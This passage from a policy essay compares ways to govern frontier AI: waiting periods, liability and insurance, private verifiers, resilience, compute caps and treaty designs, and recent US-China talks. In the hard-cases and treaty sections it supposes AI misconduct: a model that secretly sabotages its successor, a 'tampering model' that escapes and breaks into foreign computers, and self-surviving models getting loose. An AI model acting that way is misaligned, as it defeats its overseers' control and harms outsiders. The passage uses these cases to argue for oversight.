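| 15 March | Work continues | Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would end here |
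| 30 April | Work continues | A 60-day wait would end here |
| 30 May | The successor is ready | The successor is half done, and the new model joins in |
| 14 July | Work on the following model is well advanced | The successor is ready |

The 90-day wait delays the successor by only 45 days, because the old model and Northfell's staff keep working. More generally, if the new model makes development s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days causes a delay of

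w × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the work takes longer than the wait. A new model that speeds up research by just 10% would make a 90-day wait cost about eight days. One that made research ten times as fast would make it cost 81. This is a good feature in a safety rule, since the delay is longest when self-improvement is fastest. Somebody who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly can also support the rule, expecting it to cost very little.

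Critics think the figures are far too small. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait in November. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this would gain humanity 84 days over six generations of models, and only if nothing else advances during each wait. On the same assumption, six 90-day waits would gain about 18 months, or nine months if each new model doubled the speed of research.

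A company could also get around the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater". Somebody also has to decide what the new model may be used for during the wait. Anthropic's own wait exempts safety and security research, which makes sense, but methods that make a model more reliable often make it more capable too.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, suggests a longer wait, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only from nine months after its training finished. Outsiders would usually have used each model before it helped build another, so there would be more time to find its faults.

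Another proposal is to divide companies' computing power by law. Each company would have to devote at least 70% to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. This is meant to deter them from disguising capability work as safety research, since publishing that work would help their competitors. But companies might also keep their most realistic safety experiments out of that share to avoid revealing how their best models work.

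AI Futures Project's ideal policy would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's activities would cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum allowed chance. This would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, which a fixed wait would not.

The example limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe a month for each company. With three companies at the limit and independent risks, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. AI Futures Project calls this limit enormously high and contrasts it with the aviation standard, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It argues that a stricter limit might be impossible to meet while staying ahead of China.

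Regulators would also find it hard to tell whether a company had met the risk limit, because there are no past AI takeovers to help them distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. Because the estimate would be subjective, a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A waiting period is cruder, but officials can verify it by checking dates.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to control an industry end up serving the companies in it. David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's five principles within hours. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they were unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

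A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying costs $30 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.6% of it, while one with $40 million would spend 75%. But according to Parekh, the five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A business that adapts a small model for its own accounts department would pay nothing, and a start-up that can afford $139 million to rent chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP can probably afford an evaluator.

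VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. Supporters of the principles can't fully rely on both replies, because exempting small models from the law would leave that danger unaddressed, while covering them would make Sacks's complaint about costs much stronger.

Amodei has also taken positions that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and as opposing any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. An incumbent would benefit much more from a single weak federal rule with legal immunity.

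A company can sincerely want a slowdown that also serves its interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A speed limit could preserve that lead, though it could also let rivals below the threshold catch up. Karpf favours regulation and objects mainly to letting the industry run it. That objection is a good reason for Congress to write the thresholds itself and for someone other than the companies to employ the evaluators, but it is a weak argument against having thresholds at all.

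### Liability and insurance

Sacks would rely on lawsuits rather than an approval process. Constantin reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. The appeal of liability is that no official has to know in advance which model is dangerous. Companies would work out the precautions themselves because they would pay for the damage.

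An injured person who sues for negligence has to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the harm. Strict liability can make a company pay even if it was careful. American law applies it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to certain defects in products. In the EU, new rules that treat standalone software as a product start to apply on 9 December 2026. The injured person will still have to show that the software was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

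Unlike negligence law, strict liability makes Northfell liable for harm it causes even if it took every precaution that a court would call reasonable. Northfell then has to count the risk that remains after those precautions, which gives it a reason to invent better ones, or to cancel a training run that isn't worth the danger. This matters in a new field, where a court may struggle to say what reasonable care is.

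Both rules work badly when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose Northfell has $15 billion in assets and one of its models has a 0.3% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. A $50 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth far more to society than it costs, because it prevents 0.2% × $500 billion, or $1 billion, in expected damage.

Northfell can't lose more than it has. Under strict liability, what it expects to save by adding the safeguard is

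(fall in probability) × (the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

This comes to 0.2% × $15 billion, or $30 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, the safeguard might free Northfell from liability altogether and so save it 0.3% × $15 billion, or $45 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. A company that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out under either rule, because a $500 billion catastrophe would cost its owners no more than a $15 billion one.

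Compulsory insurance could help. If Northfell had to carry $100 billion in cover under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $200 million. If the insurer passed this on through a lower premium, Northfell would save four times what the safeguard cost. But the insurer would have to verify that the safeguard worked, and would probably want an auditor's report. There might also be no insurer able to offer that much cover. The entire insurance pool for American nuclear reactors is roughly $16 billion, even after more than half a century of experience with the risk.

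Insurers have no such record for catastrophic AI accidents, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that bid for public contracts to carry explicit cover. That would at least show what cover is available and at what price.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe, and American courts limit how far punitive damages can exceed the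 actual harm. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first.

Amodei wants to keep negligence law and add regulation because he thinks liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety. The Northfell figures support this. Lawsuits are well suited to harms of a few million or even a few billion dollars, but the main reason for limiting training is the risk of harm that no company could pay for.

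### Private verifiers

Governments may struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. They could instead license private organisations to do the checking and supervise those organisations. Supporters call this "regulatory markets", because the organisations would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting a public standard. Amodei's June essay names it as an alternative to testing by a government agency.

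Under the original version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private verifiers and could have revoked their licences. Developers could have voluntarily applied to a verifier to have a model certified. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have given the developer a defence in court. Developers could still have released a model that a verifier refused to certify.

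The obvious danger is a competition in leniency:

1. Every licensed verifier's certificate gives the developer the same legal protection.
2. Developers choose the verifier and pay for its work.
3. They therefore prefer the one most likely to say yes.
4. Strict verifiers lose business and have to relax their standards or close.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and a suspicious number of reports came out just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for some of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was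 within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Verifiers do compete to be lenient, but a law can largely prevent this, at least where somebody can repeat the measurement. Preventing it will be harder for AI, because two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

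The legal defence in SB 813 would make certifiers more tempted to be lenient, because an easily obtained certificate could save a developer billions in damages. But without some such reward, few developers would volunteer for a strict examination. A law that made certificates compulsory would avoid that dilemma, and would in effect create a privately run licensing system.

### Resilience

Koonin doubts that any of these systems can hold back AI for long, since they can't reach developers in other countries. He accepts that dangerous capabilities will arrive and proposes ways to limit the damage. Governments would harden power grids and other critical infrastructure, learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and help protect model weights from theft. They would also fund interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Companies have too little reason to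 pay for this research themselves, because their competitors share the benefits.

He would add narrow agreements between countries on the worst uses, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear forces. International rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA would be a model, because they control a physical step that an attacker may still need without restricting AI developers.

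Koonin presents his record-keeping duty for American developers as transparency rather than restraint, but he also likes that an examiner can require mitigations before a problem becomes a crisis. Requiring a mitigation that takes three months would, in practice, delay the model by that long.

Resilience's big advantage over every other proposal here is that it needs nobody's cooperation. A patched power grid is safer from American criminals, foreign spies and a runaway model. Resilience would still be useful if AI turned out to be much less dangerous than people fear.

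It works much better against some dangers than others. Engineers can repair a software flaw once they know about it, but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute after an outbreak has begun. Hardening known weaknesses might achieve little against a system that was better than its human opponents at finding them. Koonin also wants the United States to stay at the frontier as a goal in itself. His two aims partly conflict, because faster progress by American companies leaves everyone less time to prepare.

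### Two hard cases

Most product regulation assumes that a company sells something and that the regulator can reach the company. In the first case, Northfell builds a very capable model but doesn't sell it, using it only for its own research. In the second, a laboratory abroad, which the regulator may be unable to reach, publishes the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to download.

| Proposal | Model used only by its developer | Open-weight model from abroad |
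|---|---|---|
| Supervision, audits and evaluators | Effective if the law covers internal use | No access to the developer |
| Training licence | Effective | No authority over the developer |
| Release licence | Doesn't apply | Can bind only local companies that offer the model |
| Waiting period | Designed for this case | Doesn't bind the developer |
| Liability | Possible if an outsider is hurt | Easier against local companies that use the model |
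| Private verifiers | Little reason to seek a certificate | Can certify local products built on it |
| Resilience | Helps if the model attacks outsiders or thieves steal it | Helps whoever made the model |

The first case may already be common. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A release licence would let Northfell keep using such a model indefinitely, and so would a product-liability rule that covers only products on the market. If the model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for negligence, but if it secretly sabotaged its own successor, nobody might have grounds to sue until much later. The case for examiners, embedded evaluators and a power to halt training is strong here because only people inside the company would see the problem in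 time.

In the second case, the same powers achieve little directly. An American regulator could order cloud companies not to offer the foreign model, and a court could hold an American business liable for harm it caused with the model, but a criminal could still download it. Anthropic says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026), though it is often suspected of wanting one. It wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which some foreign developers use to copy American models.

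Domestic rules could still slow foreign developers indirectly, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Compulsory tests would also give early warning of dangerous capabilities. If examiners found in March that an American model could disable power stations, and the best foreign open-weight models were six months behind, electricity companies would have until about September to fix the weaknesses.

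## Training caps, moratoriums and treaties

Supervision, licensing and liability would all let Northfell train a larger model if it met certain conditions. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid training above some level, whatever precautions a company takes. Their proposals come in several forms:

- A timed pause stops training above a level until a fixed date, or until something happens, such as the adoption of safety rules. The 2023 open letter asked for at least six months.
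- A standing cap limits the compute of any one training run and has no end date.
- A ban on superintelligence forbids AI that is far more capable than people at practically all intellectual work, however much compute it took to train.
- Preparation forbids nothing yet. Governments locate chips, develop monitoring tools and talk to their rivals, so that they could halt training later.

A ban on superintelligence is hard to apply on its own. Northfell can't test a model before training it, and if the finished model turned out to be superintelligent, the ban would already have failed. The more detailed proposals therefore use a compute cap to keep developers well short of superintelligence.

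### Calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed it. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement doesn't specify a compute threshold or who would enforce the ban, which probably made it easier to sign.

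Senator Bernie Sanders floated a US ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September 2026 (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Later that month he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

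"Exceeds human cognitive ability" is a vague test, because AI models already do some things better than any person and others worse. The alternative test, whether a system could overthrow humanity, is closer to the real danger, but nobody can safely run it. The pause would therefore have most of the practical effect, and officials would control how long it lasted. A president could end the pause early by having weak rules written quickly, or extend it for years by leaving the rules unfinished.

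Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Fortune wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and it would still face a presidential veto under the new Democratic one.

### Four treaty designs

A national ban doesn't bind other countries, so several groups have drafted international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in their July 2026 taxonomy and found that only four set compute thresholds. The four, all from 2025, are the agreement by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

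| Design | Forbids runs above | Approval or licence needed above | Forbids clusters faster than | Regulates clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Not set | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second | 10^17 FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second | 10^18 FLOP a second |

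The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, although all four designs are meant to prevent the same kind of catastrophe. The gap is partly explained by how much each design relies on its cap. Miotti and Aguirre combine theirs with a licensing system that starts at 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could refuse a dangerous run well below the cap. Scher and colleagues don't think any regulator knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so their cap has to be low enough to prevent a catastrophe even if every official who approves a smaller run is wrong about the risk.

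They also give more weight to uncertainty. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, and a cap set too high could result in a catastrophe, whereas one set too low would lose the world some useful models. Algorithmic progress is another reason to leave a safety margin. If it cuts the compute needed threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run will match one of today's 10^27 FLOP runs after about 6.3 years, or 3.9 years if the cut is sixfold.

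The gap is also smaller in practice than it looks, because two of the designs limit the speed of clusters. If chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier examples, the fastest cluster Miotti's design allows could do only about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is 35 times Scher's cap. That cluster would take about eight years to reach Miotti's own cap of 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times as high, so a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months. These figures assume that the developer can't get around the speed limit by combining several clusters.

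A low cap is also much harder to enforce, because a developer could exceed it in 100 days with only about 290 chips, compared with 290,000 for a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

Northfell's planned training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under the two lower caps. Aguirre's and Miotti's designs would both require a licence for it, and Miotti's speed limit would stretch the run to about 19 months.

### How the strictest design would work

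Like Barnett, Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose an agreement that would start with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and use their influence to bring in almost every other country. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

Northfell could keep using its existing model, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but could not train another with that much compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, so Northfell could improve the model using at most about 1.6% of its original compute. Without such a limit, developers could get around the cap by continuing to train models they already had.

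The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the figures used above, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training runs need approval, and about five years to reach the 10^24 cap. A university department could therefore own a small cluster without being able to break the cap quickly.

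Governments would combine the detection methods described earlier to find existing chips and track new ones. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. They would check whether chips were running existing models, which would stay legal, or training new ones. Secure on-chip mechanisms could later replace some of the inspections. The United States and China could each verify compliance without having to trust the technical body.

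The most controversial part is a limit on research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but think a compute cap would soon fail without one. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. As algorithms improve, clusters that are too small to monitor can do more each year.
2. A single invention can speed this up without warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.
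3. If research continues, dangerous training will eventually fit on ordinary computers, which nobody could monitor without extreme intrusion.

A job that takes 290 chips today will fit within the 16-chip limit in about two years and eight months if progress is threefold a year, or in less than 20 months if it is sixfold.

The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the inspections. It would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors examining a permitted medium-sized training run would check that it used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had broken the research rules.

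A ban on publishing more efficient training methods would be difficult to enforce fairly, since a method that works for a driving system might also train a better language model. In the United States, the ban would also face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a compute cap would. Making it part of a treaty wouldn't help, because treaties can't override constitutional rights.

If a country stayed outside the agreement or broke its rules, members would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then move to diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could take other steps to disrupt the country's AI work. Barnett accepts that this might mean military force in extreme cases.

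### Barnett's closing window

Some governments may not want a halt now but may want to be able to impose one later. In August 2026, Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement by Scher and colleagues, argued that governments could lose that ability. He groups the causes under hardware, compute thresholds, dangerous models and politics, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
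|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners learn to fool the monitoring | Existing chips spread out of sight; too many factories make new ones | |
| Compute thresholds | | Training works across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; someone releases one; a model that can survive without human help gets loose |
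| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes, for instance through a US-China war | |

Training a catastrophically dangerous model is the most important of the fifteen causes in this scheme, because eight of the others can lead directly to it and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett counts models that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous, though they might not look especially dangerous. If such a model existed, limits on human researchers would achieve much less, and governments would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training.

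Governments may not know when they have reached the point of no return, because nobody can measure exactly how many untracked chips are too many or predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Barnett therefore wants governments to take some fairly cheap steps now. They would track chips, encourage small customers to rent them, and restrict exports of chip-making equipment so that production stayed in a few places. They would also fund research into monitoring tools and make companies report their models' capabilities, their chip stocks and any serious incidents. The United States and China could also start telling each other where their large data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become.

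These steps make sense even for a government that never wants a full halt, because slowing AI or requiring particular safety methods takes much the same monitoring. But they would not directly stop any of the developments in the last column of the table. Algorithms would keep improving, and Northfell could legally train a model that automates research while officials were still registering chips. Preparation can keep a halt practical for a few more years, but probably not indefinitely unless somebody also slows the research.

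### Nuclear models

Many people who want an international body for AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their example. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency for the most capable AI projects. Under their proposal, projects above some level of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used their models.

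The IAEA's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, mainly by measuring how much material each country has. An AI agency could count chips in a similar way. However, the IAEA has used the same estimate of the plutonium needed for one bomb, eight kilograms, for decades. The number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year, so an AI agency would have to look for ever smaller stocks.

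The IAEA also can't force a country to stop. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same arrangement could help discipline a smaller country but couldn't enforce its rules against the two leading AI powers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain in which five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other members and keep the means to build dangerous systems away from non-members.

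President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason there aren't more. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

A direct copy would also suit AI badly because it would let the leading countries continue. That may be tolerable for weapons that stay under their owners' control, but the danger of losing control of AI is greatest where the most capable models are. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China special power over the agreement but hold them to the same cap as everyone else. They would still reward countries for joining, with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

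### The main objections

Critics doubt that any of this is feasible. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of US senators, and Koonin expects states to abandon agreements when complying becomes expensive. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is lacking, but think it could develop if leaders came to believe the danger was real. They describe a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building. Hostile powers accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties, but the inspectors counted large missiles and bombers, which are much harder to hide than 290 chips.

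A halt would also delay medical treatments and other benefits. Advocates reply that people could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialised ones. How convincing this is depends on what one believes about the risk. If better general-purpose AI would save a million lives a year, a ten-year halt would mean ten million more deaths. With a world population of eight billion, the halt would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. People who think the chance is 10% will find that easy to believe, but those who think it is negligible, or that a halt would only move the danger to a secret laboratory, will not.

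Countries that complied would fall behind any that trained in secret. Scher and colleagues propose inspections and penalties to prevent this, and they also discuss countries that quit openly. Their agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI. A government that seized 100,000 H100s on its territory could therefore exceed the 10^24 cap in about seven hours and finish a 10^26 run in 29 days. If members had instead destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues hope that strong enforcement would make up for the shorter warning. This is least convincing if the United States or China quits, because attacking a nuclear-armed state would itself risk a catastrophe.

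It is also unclear how a halt would end, though advocates have suggested conditions. Scher and colleagues mention a research field that has been solving problems in making AI behave as intended for several years, and broad agreement that its methods would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Some AI companies hope that AI can do much of this safety research itself, which would allow a much shorter pause. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might not be able to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

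None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, so whoever judges whether they have been met will have a lot of power. The default also matters, because a six-month pause ends unless governments agree to extend it, while an open-ended halt continues until they agree to lift it. A fixed term with regular votes on renewal would be a compromise, though each vote would give governments an easy opportunity to leave.

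Finally, a halt could concentrate power. Governments would monitor large data centres, keep track of researchers and decide which experiments were legal. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They argue that the current path is worse, because superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their argument is strong if the only alternative to a halt is an unregulated race, but weaker if governments could instead require licensing or inspection of frontier developers, which would restrain the same companies without tracking thousands of scientists.

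Countries outside the executive council might object for a different reason, because the United States and China would write the rules for everyone. After the two governments' September summit, García Herrero (2026) complained in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe and the rest of the world were not part of the conversation.

### What the United States and China have agreed

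Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, and neither meeting produced a limit on training. Few people had expected one. Before the September summit in Washington, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two countries could cooperate more narrowly on the worst risks.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI in general, which could cause confusion if anyone later proposed a treaty banning superintelligence. The White House didn't make clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel,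 or what each side would have to tell the other.

The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Xi said the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also quotes Trump as saying earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

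Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Reuters reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

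It is hard to tell how much further the agreement goes. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and at other times of "major" military actions, and the narrower wording could allow a drone to choose small targets by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement also concerns the use of AI, which is harder to verify than training. Inspectors could visit a command centre and still not know whether the officer there was making decisions or just approving whatever the software recommended.

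Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes AI chips and export controls as major unresolved disputes. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a position close to the opposite of supporting a shared cap.

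The incident channel and the dialogue resemble the first stage of what Scher and colleagues propose. If Northfell's tampering model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. But nothing announced so far would require them to tell China about the training run beforehand or to stop it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business was tariffs.
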